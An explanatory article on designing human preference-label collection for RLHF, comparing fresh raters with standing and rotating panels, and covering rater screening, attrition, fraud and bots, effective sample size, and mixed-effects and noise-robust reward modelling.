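# Fresh versus repeated raters in human feedback collection

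## How preference labels are collected and who supplies them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of what the models write. A rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and this choice is called a preference label. Developers collect thousands or millions of labels, train a second model to predict them, and use its scores to adjust the language model. The raters may be forty contractors who stay for the whole project, or tens of thousands of website visitors who vote two or three times and leave. Both arrangements can produce a hundred thousand labels, but the labels differ in their errors and in what a developer can learn from them, because a returning rater brings the same tastes to every comparison and may judge differently after a month of practice.

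### From a choice to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the models that preceded ChatGPT. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers written by raters. The fine-tuned model then produced several responses to a prompt, usually a request that a customer had typed into OpenAI's Playground, and a rater ranked them from best to worst. Each pair in the ranking gives one preference label. The team used these labels to train a reward model, which gives a response to a prompt a single numerical score. In the last step, the language model answered further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting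 point. Raters play no part in this last step, so their rankings affect the finished model only through the reward model, and training also rewards any taste they share, such as one for long answers.

The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors by their paired contests, connects the labels to the scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for two responses to the same prompt, then

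P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on how far A's score lies above B's. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, 88% when it leads by two and 95% when it leads by three. In training, the developer starts with the raters' choices and looks for scores that would make those choices likely. Each label adds a penalty of −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). The penalty is 0.13 if the reward model scores the preferred response two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it two points below. Adding a constant to every score does not change these probabilities or penalties, so only differences between scores have meaning.

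The formula has no term for the rater, so two labels from one person enter the sum in the same way as two labels from different people, and disagreement between people counts as chance variation around a shared score. Such disagreement is common; the InstructGPT raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) uses a version of the formula that gives each user i a separate utility function u_i. The probability that user i prefers model m to model m′ on task t is then sigmoid(β(u_i(t, m) − u_i(t, m′))), where β sets how closely choices follow utilities. A developer needs more than one comparison from the same person to estimate that person's utilities.

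Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank four to nine responses at a time to speed up the work. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, but those 36 labels come from one person looking at one prompt, so they carry much less information than 36 separate judgements would. When the team shuffled the pairs into the dataset as if they were unrelated, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Processing all the pairs from each ranking together fixed the problem. Other developers ask raters which response is better and whether it is "slightly better" or "much better", with any grades in between, but usually keep only which response was preferred for training.

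### Human labels in 2026

Raters are no longer the only source of comparisons. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, developers automatically pair a correct response with an incorrect one. AI models also judge pairs, and the balance between human and AI judgements in the newest models is not public. Human labels still matter. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, calls reward models the predominant mechanism in RLHF and describes their training data as millions of human judgements. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a smaller set of human-verified labels guides AI models that label on a much larger scale.

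People also judge finished systems. Visitors to Arena, a public site, compare anonymous models, and their votes contribute to some of the most widely cited rankings. *DSArena* (2026) applies the same blind voting to reports produced by data-science agents. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collected the values behind people's preferences on contested prompts as well as their rankings, and used the resulting rubrics to compare models of the GPT-5 family.

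Developers who want new labels mostly buy them. According to Lambert, a typical contract runs for about six weeks, the vendor delivers a batch each week, and the buyer expects to discard much of the early data. The responses being labeled should come from the current family of models, because labels on another model's output help less. But as the model improves, raters see different responses in week six than in week one, so a shift in their choices may come from a change in the raters or in the responses.

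### Six choices and three designs

Choosing between fresh and repeated raters involves at least six decisions. A developer decides how many raters to use, how many labels each gives, and over how many sessions. The developer also decides whether several raters see the same item, meaning the same prompt with the same responses, whether any rater sees an item twice, and whether to store who gave each label.

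Sixty labels from one person may come from one afternoon or ten short visits, and only the separate visits allow time for that person's standards to change. Showing an item to many raters measures how much they disagree with each other, while showing it to the same rater again measures that rater's consistency. Aiyer and Shao use n for the number of user-task combinations and d for the number of repeated comparisons within each. If d = 1, the dataset contains no direct measurement of any rater's consistency, however large n is.

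Whether raters are fresh or repeated determines how many people a developer needs and how many sessions each person completes. Suppose a developer wants 300 raters a week for ten weeks, with five labels from each rater per week, or 15,000 labels in all. With one session per rater per week, this takes 3,000 people if the raters are new each week, or 300 people completing ten sessions each if the same raters return.

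- In a **fresh-rater design** each person gives one or a few labels, usually in one session, and the developer does not invite them back. The ten weeks take 3,000 people with five labels each.
- In a **standing panel** a fixed group returns for many sessions. The same 300 people come every week and give 50 labels each.
- In a **rotating panel** each rater serves a set number of sessions and overlapping groups replace one another. If the term is three weeks, 100 people leave and 100 join each week. The ten weeks take 1,200 people, none of whom gives more than 15 labels.

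A cohort is the group of people who join a panel together, and a rater's tenure is the number of sessions they have taken part in, including the current one. From the third week on, the rotating panel in this example has 100 raters at tenure one, 100 at tenure two and 100 at tenure three, so newcomers and experienced raters can be compared within the same week. A standing panel doesn't allow this comparison because everyone's tenure rises together. None of the three designs determines whether items overlap or repeat, or whether the data include rater identities.

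### Where existing collections fall

InstructGPT is the clearest example of a standing panel. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test, trained them, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The same workforce wrote example answers, ranked outputs and carried out the main evaluations of the finished models. The reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts, or about 825 rankings per rater if they shared the work equally. To see whether the result depended on particular people, Ouyang and colleagues split the raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of raters in their training data with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6%. The drop in accuracy is small, but all five groups were hired and instructed in the same way, and the test does not show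 how the public would have chosen.

Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset (HH), also from 2022, likewise drew many comparisons from few raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists 115 raters, while *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) lists 143. By either count, the dataset's 169,352 comparisons average more than a thousand per rater.

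Arena, by contrast, collects a few votes from each of many visitors. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Because visitors write their own prompts, two visitors rarely judge the same item.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed Arena's public log of 1.8 million votes up to August 2024, concentrating on the 1.26 million votes between models whose versions never changed. In that set, 6% of the voter identifiers appeared over a month or more, and these regulars account for 29% of the votes. They average about 15 votes each, compared with 2.4 for the others. The identifiers come from network addresses, so one person on two networks counts twice and an office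 behind one address may count once. Even so, Arena is a fresh-rater collection with a volunteer panel inside it. Arrivals and departures overlap as in a rotating panel, but visitors choose how long they stay, and those who stay for months are people who like voting.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,500 people in late 2023, and 1,396 of them went on to talk with 21 language models. Most held six conversations, and the whole task took 70 minutes on average. They rated each response with a slider instead of picking a winner, which produced 68,371 scores that developers can later convert into comparisons. PRISM raters supplied far more labels than Arena visitors, but mostly within a single visit, so labels and sessions need to be counted separately.

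Two years later, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recruited 530 of the same people to judge four models, some of which the team had trained on the 2023 ratings, and linked over 67,000 new judgements to the old profiles. The participants returned only once, which is too little for a standing panel, and no new cohort joined. The study also had an AI model play each participant. These simulated raters reproduced the overall ranking of the models but predicted individual judgements much less well than people's own consistency would allow. This is one reason developers who care about individuals still need human raters.

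Zhang and colleagues released the largest of the newer public collections, Community Alignment. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid raters in five countries, with a median of 26 conversations each. At PRISM's pace of about nine minutes a conversation, 26 conversations would take about four hours, longer than most people would work in one sitting. At least ten raters saw each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can directly compare how different people judge the same responses. It is rarer for the same rater to judge the same comparison twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which kept 821 judgements from 87 raters, ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices.

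| Collection | Source | Raters | Labels | Labels per rater | Nearest design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Ouyang and colleagues | about 40 | rankings on 33,000 prompts | about 825 rankings (mean) | standing panel |
| HH | Zhang and colleagues | 115 | 169,352 | about 1,470 (mean) | standing panel |
| Arena to January 2024 | Chiang and colleagues | 90,051 | about 240,000 | 2.7 (mean) | fresh raters, with regulars |
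| PRISM | Kirk and colleagues | 1,396 | 27,172 choices | 19 (median) | fresh raters, long session |
| Community Alignment | Zhang and colleagues | 3,603 | 233,319 | 67 (median) | between fresh and standing |
| PRISM-X | Kirk and colleagues | 530 | 67,821 judgements | 128 (mean) | one return wave |

None of these is a rotating panel.

### Identities and time stamps

Later researchers can study raters only if the release shows which labels came from the same rater and when each was given. PRISM gives every participant a pseudonymous identifier and every conversation a time stamp, but collection lasted only one month, too short to show slow change. Labels can be grouped by rater in Community Alignment but not in HH. MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons, records the rater and the time spent on each judgement. *ResponseRank* (2025) relies on both, and had to draw its training samples rater by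 rater because a random draw of comparisons could have left some raters with a single label.

Arena's data releases differ in whether they include the conversation text and whether they identify raters. The first, from LMSYS (2023), the group that then ran the site, has 33,000 conversations from April to June 2023, with full text, anonymised user identifiers and time stamps. The much larger 2024 log that Chen and colleagues used has hashed identifiers and times but no prompts or answers. LMArena (2025) published 140,000 conversations with text, and the main fields it lists include an identifier for each session and the order of the votes within it, but no identifier for the person. About 70% of those votes are the first in their session. Someone who voted on Monday and again on Thursday would look like two people, so researchers cannot use the 2025 release to tell whether a rater's judgement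 changed between visits.

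## Who is recruited, screened out and lost

A preference dataset contains answers from people who joined, passed the project's checks and stayed. On open voting sites, visitors mostly decide for themselves whether to take part. Standing panels screen raters with a hiring test and later dismiss those who do poor work. They also lose raters who choose to leave.

### Volunteers on open sites

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that Arena's voters first choose to use the site and then choose to vote. Arena records no preference from someone who reads both answers and leaves without voting. LMArena presents the steady rotation of users as a way to reduce bias. Rotation does limit the influence of any one person's taste, but less than the number of users suggests. The most active 1% of voter identifiers cast 22% of the votes that Chen and colleagues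 studied. Rotation also doesn't correct for a taste that most visitors share, because the new users chose to come to the site too.

How a site is promoted also affects who votes. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government site that had gathered over 250,000 votes by February 2026. Visitors need no account and receive no payment, and the site keeps only a short-term session identifier. Schools and universities use it widely, and the team expected a national digital-skills programme to bring in more than 1.5 million students during 2026. The site has no profiles of its voters, and it gives equal weight to a student voting as a class exercise and a programmer comparing coding models.

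Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, measured how much model rankings depend on who does the rating. They recruited 23,404 participants in the US and UK through Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants for online studies, and balanced the sample by age, ethnicity and politics. They ranked 28 models for each group. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. A site that attracts mostly young people could therefore produce a noticeably different ranking, and nobody can correct for this by reweighting the votes unless the site records ages. All three researchers work for Prolific, which has an interest in showing that recruitment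 matters. Balancing the sample also leaves some self-selection, since even the participants over 55 are people who do online studies for money.

### Careless and dishonest votes

Some visitors click at random, and others want a particular model to win. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) simulated both kinds of voter with 55,000 Arena votes. Replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two of the three models tested by five places and did not move the third. Giving the same share of votes to a chosen model raised it by at least four places in all three cases. These models appeared in fewer than a tenth of the comparisons, which made their ranks easier to move. Nobody knows what share of real votes is careless or dishonest.

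*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that roughly a thousand votes are enough to alter a simulated copy of the leaderboard. The researchers worked with Arena's developers on defences, including bot detection, vote rate limits and a search for suspicious users. These make an attack harder, but someone who changes network address still looks like a new visitor, and requiring proof of identity would probably drive away many honest voters.

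Careless votes are hard to identify because attentive people disagree too. Zhao and colleagues gave four computer-science students clear guidelines and unlimited time to judge answers to open-ended questions, and the students' agreement was often close to chance. A voter who keeps disagreeing with others may be bored or may have different tastes. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each person's overall ranking of the models with everyone else's, since people agree more about which models are better in general than about single answers. This doesn't work for an Arena visitor who casts only two or three votes, because those are too few to give an overall ranking.

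### Paid newcomers and AI-assisted answers

Paid participants who are new to a project are rarely new to this kind of work. *Nonnaïveté among Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers* (Chandler, Mueller and Paolacci, 2014) pooled records from studies on Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs and found that the busiest 10% of workers had supplied 41% of the responses. Researchers often require experience. For example, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) accepted only people with an approval rate above 98% and, on Mechanical Turk, at least 100 approved tasks. Such people know what an attention check looks like, and some may have compared chatbot answers for another project. A rotating panel that recruits them will have practised raters at tenure one, so comparing tenure one with tenure three may understate the effect of experience.

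Paid participants can also pass the work to a chatbot. Estimates of how many do so vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. In Xu and Malkin's survey of 250 people in mid-2025, fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific and more than 80% on Mechanical Turk appeared to have used AI for at least one free-text answer. They inferred this from signs such as pasted text, and they counted people who used AI to tidy a sentence the same as people who had it write the whole answer. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, that looked for text no human had written. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, and the lead researcher attributed most of the flagged responses to old-fashioned scripted bots. Both studies recruited people with high approval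 ratings, so a high rating is weak protection against AI or bot answers on Mechanical Turk.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved* (Guntuku, 2026) uses more direct evidence, matching ChatGPT histories donated by workers on one research platform to 712,930 submissions. The workers had AI help with only 1% of the submissions, although 68% of them had used it at least once. The method misses other chatbots and anyone unwilling to share a history. Half of the assisted submissions involved closed answers, such as multiple choice, which the platform's AI detector does not cover. Workers were almost always paid for assisted submissions, even where the instructions banned AI.

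Closed answers matter here because a preference label is usually just a click. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text reported seeing AI-generated answers, and the most common clue was the writing style, which is absent when a rater only chooses between response A and response B.

Software can also complete a whole survey without a person. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed quality checks 99.8% of the time over 6,000 trials. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that such work overstates the danger and conflates distinct risks. One of these five researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Westwood in turn objected to the Prolific-funded study because the company has a financial stake and has not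 let outsiders test its detector. Westwood's experiment shows that passing an attention check no longer proves a person is present, but it doesn't estimate how often bots take part.

Human fraud is older and may still be the larger problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports a trade in Mechanical Turk worker accounts and traces much apparent bot activity to people in other countries who know little English. Recruitment companies respond with identity checks. In *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, Prolific promises customers double the cost of any submission that its own software flags as non-human, but this doesn't cover submissions the software misses.

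A reward model can tolerate a fair number of bad labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted increasing shares of the training labels for models of up to two billion parameters, and the reward signal halved only when between one sixth and one third of the labels were wrong. Scores on the standard accuracy test hardly changed, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the damage. Raters who consult the same chatbot could do more harm than raters who click at random, because their errors skew the labels in the same direction.

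### Hiring and dismissing a panel

OpenAI's 2022 hiring test for InstructGPT raters is unusually well documented. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model outputs, and the researchers checked how often these answers matched their own. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded out of seven, and said which cultural groups' sensitive speech they felt able to recognise. The approximate pass marks were 75% agreement and a grade of six. OpenAI was therefore unlikely to hire a careful reader who often ranked outputs differently from its researchers.

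Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. These raters agreed with one another 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened raters. The test did not visibly increase agreement, although the two groups may have judged different items.

Newer practice is harder to document. According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models, working from long instructions that buyer and vendor agree on. As of 2026, no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developer collected them. A buyer may not know whom the vendor rejected. Petrova and colleagues, however, publish their removal rule. An AI model checked each conversation for one-word messages, repeated pasting and other signs of low effort, and participants who received three warnings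 had to leave. The rule affected under 1.6% of the sample and did not depend on which model a person preferred.

Dismissing raters for low agreement has a different effect, because it can remove careful raters who hold a minority preference. Suppose 80% of raters prefer the shorter of two equally accurate answers, 20% prefer the longer one, and everyone judges carefully. Two randomly chosen raters agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If the project dismisses everyone who often disagrees with the majority, agreement rises to 100%, although nobody is rating more carefully. This also changes the reward model. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an 80–20 split corresponds to a score gap of 1.4 points, whereas unanimous labels keep widening the gap for as long as training continues. The majority's preference for brevity then looks universal, and the language model learns it more strongly than the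 original group would have wanted. Dismissing people who contradict themselves can also shift average ratings, including ratings of harm.

### Trained staff and outside raters

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared highly educated in-house raters, who had been through several rounds of training, with outside raters from the general public. Both groups judged the same 209 items, each with a prompt and two responses from a Chinese language model, and could choose either response or call them equal. The groups gave the same answer on 70% of the items and opposite answers on 4.5%, or about nine items. On the remaining quarter, one group called the responses equal and the other preferred one.

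The groups therefore disagreed more often about whether a difference in quality was worth reporting than about which response was better. Training could explain this, since instructions usually tell raters when to call a tie, but so could education or the kind of person who takes a permanent job judging text. Yan and colleagues' groups differed in all three respects, so separating their effects would require, for example, training a random half of the outside raters and comparing them with the other half. The study also didn't compare two groups of outside raters with each other, and they too might have matched on only 70% of items.

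In a follow-up, GPT-4 labeled 85 items, chosen mainly because the two groups had disagreed on them. Its labels matched the in-house raters' 64% of the time and the outside raters' 44% of the time. It is still unclear whether the in-house raters noticed more errors or had learned conventions that GPT-4 also follows.

### What a track record can reveal

Screening out careless raters is worthwhile, and it works much better when raters return. Suppose a project tests raters on comparisons that have reference answers, which careful raters match 75% of the time and random clickers match 50% of the time. A fresh rater in the ten-week example gives only five labels. Even if all five are test items, a pass mark of four passes 19% of the random clickers and rejects 37% of the careful raters. A standing panel member gives 50 labels. If all 50 are test items, a pass mark of 32 reduces both error rates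 to about 3%.

The longer record makes a careful rater with unusual tastes more likely to fail. With a pass mark of 64%, someone who matches the reference 60% of the time fails the 50-label test about two times in three, and fails 96% of the time over 500 labels. The extra labels make the project surer that the rater differs from the reference, but they cannot show that the reference is right. Test items with a verifiable answer, such as a sum that one response gets wrong, avoid much of this problem.

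Track records also help against AI-assisted answering, because a few people do most of it. In the submissions Guntuku examined, 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted ones. A project that could identify these workers over several weeks would remove most of the problem by dismissing very few people.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a way to identify raters who copy an AI model's answers from their choices alone. An AI model labels some of the same items, and the project groups those items by the AI's label. Within each group, it checks whether two raters agree more often when they judge the same item than when they judge different ones. Careful raters do, because they respond to features of the item that the AI's label leaves out. A rater who always copies the AI shows almost no difference and scores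 close to zero.

The method needs several answers from each rater and more than one rater per item, so it doesn't suit a site where visitors write their own prompts. It can detect people who copy on some items and answer honestly on others, but people who blend the AI's answer with their own are harder to catch. A careful rater whose tastes differ from everyone else's may also score badly.

### Raters who leave

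Panels also lose people whom researchers want to keep. PRISM-X brought back fewer than four in ten of the original participants after two years. Small losses also add up, so a panel that loses 5% of its members each week has about 60% of them left after ten weeks. Those who stay may differ from those who leave. If people who dislike reading violent text leave first, the panel will look more tolerant of violence even though no individual has changed their mind. Hiring replacements through the same test restores the panel's size, but the new members may leave for the same reasons.

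A rater's labels stop whether the rater is dismissed or quits, so a project needs to record which happened and keep the labels the rater had already given. The project can then check whether the raters who left had similar preferences, and use this information in any later correction for attrition.

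## How the number of labels per rater affects a reward model's errors

A rater may pick the longer of two answers because it has something most people would like. The rater may also personally prefer detail, feel unusually patient that day, or click the wrong button. Collecting more labels from the same rater averages out the wrong clicks but not the personal preference for detail.

### Four parts of a label

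Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two responses, and scores each label 1 if the rater chose the longer one and 0 if not. Each label is then a sum of four parts:

label = shared preference + rater's stable taste + session effect + momentary noise.

The shared preference is the average rate across the population the developer cares about, say 0.60. A rater's stable taste is the difference between that person's long-run rate and 0.60. The session effect is a shift from that long-run rate that lasts one sitting, perhaps because the rater is in a hurry. Momentary noise is whatever remains, including slips and the peculiarities of each pair.

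If R raters each complete S sessions of k labels, and the parts vary independently, the variance of the average label is

σ²(rater)/R + σ²(session)/(RS) + σ²(noise)/(RSk).

The first variance, σ²(rater), or V for short, is the lasting disagreement between raters. Longer sessions raise k and reduce only the noise term. Extra sessions reduce both the session and noise terms. Neither changes V/R, which falls only when more raters take part.

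This method comes from generalizability theory, a branch of educational measurement. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial that draws on Brennan's 2001 account, describes the theory as a way to estimate how far a score would carry over to other conditions that the researcher considers equally acceptable. The researcher estimates the variances in a pilot, then calculates how reliable the scores would be with other numbers of raters and tasks. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) did this for essays, starting from 30 writers, two human raters and seven AI raters. The tutorial also separates errors that reorder responses from errors that shift every score up or down. When a rater chooses between two responses, the shifts cancel because a harsh rater is harsh on both. V therefore contains only disagreement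 about what makes one response better.

The ten-week project described earlier, with its 15,000 labels, illustrates the size of each term. Suppose σ²(rater) is 0.012, σ²(session) is 0.006 and σ²(noise) is 0.222. These values are invented, and the first means that a typical rater's long-run rate lies about 11 percentage points from the average. The table gives each term in millionths and the standard error of the average in percentage points.

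| Design | Raters | Rater term | Session term | Noise term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh raters | 3,000 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 14.8 | 0.46 |
| Rotating panel | 1,200 | 10.9 | 2.0 | 14.8 | 0.53 |
| Standing panel, ten sessions each | 300 | 40.0 | 2.0 | 14.8 | 0.75 |
| Same 300 people, one session of 50 labels | 300 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 14.8 | 0.86 |

The rotating panel's error is close to that of fresh raters because nobody on the panel gives more than 15 labels. Spreading the standing panel's work over ten sessions reduces its error a little, but most of that error comes from having only 300 people.

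The formula assumes that session effects are independent across raters. If a vendor issues new instructions, all raters' choices may shift together, and averaging over raters will not remove the shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose as a hypothesis to test that prolonged exposure to distressing material could similarly push many raters towards emotionally validating answers at once. The evidence of strain they cite comes mostly from content moderation, not from people comparing chatbot answers.

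A developer needs repeated labels from the same raters, both within and across sessions, to estimate the separate variances of stable taste, session effects and noise. Labels from different sessions separate a rater's stable taste from session effects, and labels from the same session separate session effects from noise. If each rater attends only one session, the developer can't distinguish taste from session effects, and if each rater gives only one label, the developer can't distinguish any of the three. A fresh-rater design can therefore produce a precise average without showing why people disagreed. To divide the noise further into slips and firm reactions to a particular pair, the developer has to ask the same rater about the same pair again.

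### What 12,000 labels are worth

Length is a useful test case because raters often favour longer responses. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured the preference for more verbose responses on a scale where zero means no preference, and found 0.34 in MultiPref, 0.26 in PRISM and 0.16 in Arena votes.

Survey statisticians have a shortcut for repeated answers, due to Leslie Kish. Let m be the number of labels per rater and ρ the within-rater correlation, which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between raters. The design effect is

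1 + (m − 1)ρ,

and dividing the number of labels by it gives the effective sample size, the number of labels from separate people that would give an equally precise average.

Suppose a developer has 12,000 labels on pairs that differ in length, and ρ is 0.05. If 40 raters gave 300 labels each, the design effect is 1 + 299 × 0.05, or 15.95, and the labels are equivalent to about 750 independent labels. If 4,000 raters gave three each, the design effect is 1.10 and the labels are equivalent to about 10,900 independent ones. With a true preference of 60%, the 95% margin of error is 3.5 percentage points for the 40 raters and 0.9 for the 4,000. An analyst who ignored the grouping of labels by rater would report 0.9 in both cases.

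Asking the 40 raters for more labels hardly helps. Their effective sample size cannot exceed R/ρ, which is 800 here, however many labels they give. Ten times as many labels, 120,000 in all, would give an effective sample size of 795.

Community Alignment has only about 1.4 times as many comparisons as HH. But by the same arithmetic, if every rater in each dataset had contributed equally and ρ were 0.05, Community Alignment would be worth about 56,000 labels on the length question and HH about 2,300.

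Raters rarely contribute equally, and unequal contributions increase the design effect. In the Arena votes that Chen and colleagues analysed, identifiers averaged about three votes each, which would give a design effect of 1.1 if all contributed equally. But the busiest 1% of identifiers, with about 70 votes each, raise it to at least 1.8. A few very active raters can therefore undo part of the benefit of having many raters, unless the analyst gives their votes less weight.

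A dataset's effective sample size varies from question to question because ρ does. Nearly everyone prefers an answer that addresses the prompt to one that ignores it. Differences between raters barely affect that judgement, so 12,000 labels have an effective sample size close to 12,000, whoever gave them. Using a small panel lowers the effective sample size mainly on matters of taste, where raters differ more.

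Adding raters also doesn't fix a badly designed comparison. In the legal tasks of *JudgmentBench* (2026), the better outputs were usually longer, so raters who chose them might have been responding to quality or to length. The researchers regenerated the weaker outputs to reverse which was longer, and returning raters judged 300 of the new pairs. Under the researchers' assumptions, about 66% of the original preference above chance was associated with length. Having 4,000 raters judge only the original pairs would have produced a very precise estimate of the combined effect of quality and length, but would not have separated the two.

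### Estimating how much raters differ

The 0.05 value is an assumption. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured the corresponding correlation among RLHF raters. They focus on similarity between colleagues at one vendor, which can matter even if each person labels only once. With 1,000 workers in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the effective number of workers is 48.

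A mixed-effects model can estimate such differences if the data record which rater gave each label. It combines effects shared by all raters with effects that vary between them. *Who and What?* (2026) explains the two usual kinds of varying effect. A random intercept gives each rater a baseline, such as a tendency to score high. A random slope lets a feature of the item affect raters differently, so that one rater likes bullet points and another dislikes them. Preference data mostly call for random slopes, because a rater's baseline shifts the scores of both responses equally and cancels out when they are compared.

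Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, fitted a random-slope model to Community Alignment. For rater a, the probability of choosing the first response is

sigmoid(α + β_a·z + γ·ℓ),

where z is the difference between the responses on some feature, ℓ is the difference in word count, and the slopes β_a follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. A larger τ means that raters disagree more about the feature. By far the most divisive was paragraphs versus bulleted lists, with a τ of 0.42, against 0.22 for the next. Most raters preferred lists, but the model estimates that 18% preferred paragraphs.

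These figures provide a rough check on the assumed correlation of 0.05. For two responses one standard deviation apart on the feature, a τ of 0.42 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.04, and a τ of 0.22 to about 0.01. ρ is higher for pairs that differ more on the feature. So 0.05 is reasonable for a divisive style feature but probably too high for most features. The figures don't show whether it is reasonable for length, because the model uses the same word-count coefficient γ for every rater.

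An older model allows for habits as well as tastes. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation*, write rater u's choice between items i and j as

(θ_i + δ_i^u) − (θ_j + δ_j^u) + γ^u + noise.

Here θ is the common score, δ^u is the rater's departure from it, and γ^u is the rater's tendency to click on one side of the screen. Compared with a single common ranking, the model cut test error by 22% for judgements of people's ages from photographs, 37% for image quality and 12% for the appeal of universities. Part of the gain came from clicking habits rather than taste. In the image-quality data, several of the raters with the strongest departures had clicked on the left every time, because the website selected the left button by default.

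The 340 raters in the university data averaged 26 comparisons each, and the model assigned a personal ranking to only seven of them. Others seemed to differ just as much from the common ranking but had given too few answers for the model to rule out chance. Mixed-effects models commonly handle such raters by partial pooling. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) gives a rater's own estimate the weight τ²/(τ² + the estimate's sampling variance) and gives the population average the rest, so a rater with five labels ends up near the average, while one with 500 mostly keeps their own estimate.

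### Random flips and shared tastes

Random mistakes and a panel's shared taste both produce labels that misrepresent the population, but they do different damage to a reward model. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analyse labels that flip at a constant rate ε, whatever the pair. If response A's true score lies Δr above B's, the data will show A as the winner with probability

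(1 − ε)·sigmoid(Δr) + ε·sigmoid(−Δr) = ε + (1 − 2ε)·sigmoid(Δr).

The first term covers raters who preferred A and whose labels did not flip, and the second covers raters who preferred B and whose labels flipped. The two sides are equal because sigmoid(−Δr) = 1 − sigmoid(Δr).

With a flip rate of 10%, a two-point lead wins 80% of comparisons instead of 88%, and the reward model fits it as a lead of 1.4. A three-point lead shrinks to 1.8, and no lead wins more than 90%. But as long as the flip rate is below one half, the better response still wins more often than it loses, and a larger lead still wins more often than a smaller one, so the flips shrink the gaps between scores without changing the order of the responses.

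Careless clicking fits the same formula. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) treats an AI model as choosing by fair coin toss on a share α of the comparisons and by the Bradley–Terry formula on the rest. Half of the coin tosses agree with the choice it would otherwise have made, so the flip rate ε is half of α. A rater who clicks at random without reading on 20% of pairs therefore has a flip rate of 10%.

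Flips make learning slower. In Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, the bound on the trained model's error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε) and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. A flip rate of 10% therefore calls for about 1.6 times as many labels, and a rate of 30% for about six times as many. If the developer knows ε, a corrected penalty removes the shrinkage on average:

[(1 − ε) × penalty for the recorded choice − ε × penalty for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2ε).

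Real mistakes are unlikely to be this uniform. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) simulates what it describes as a more realistic pattern, in which labels are flipped more often on close pairs than on clear ones. The better response still wins most comparisons under that pattern, as long as every pair's flip rate is below one half. Raters also differ in how consistently they choose, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes models that multiply the score gap between two responses by a separate reliability for each rater.

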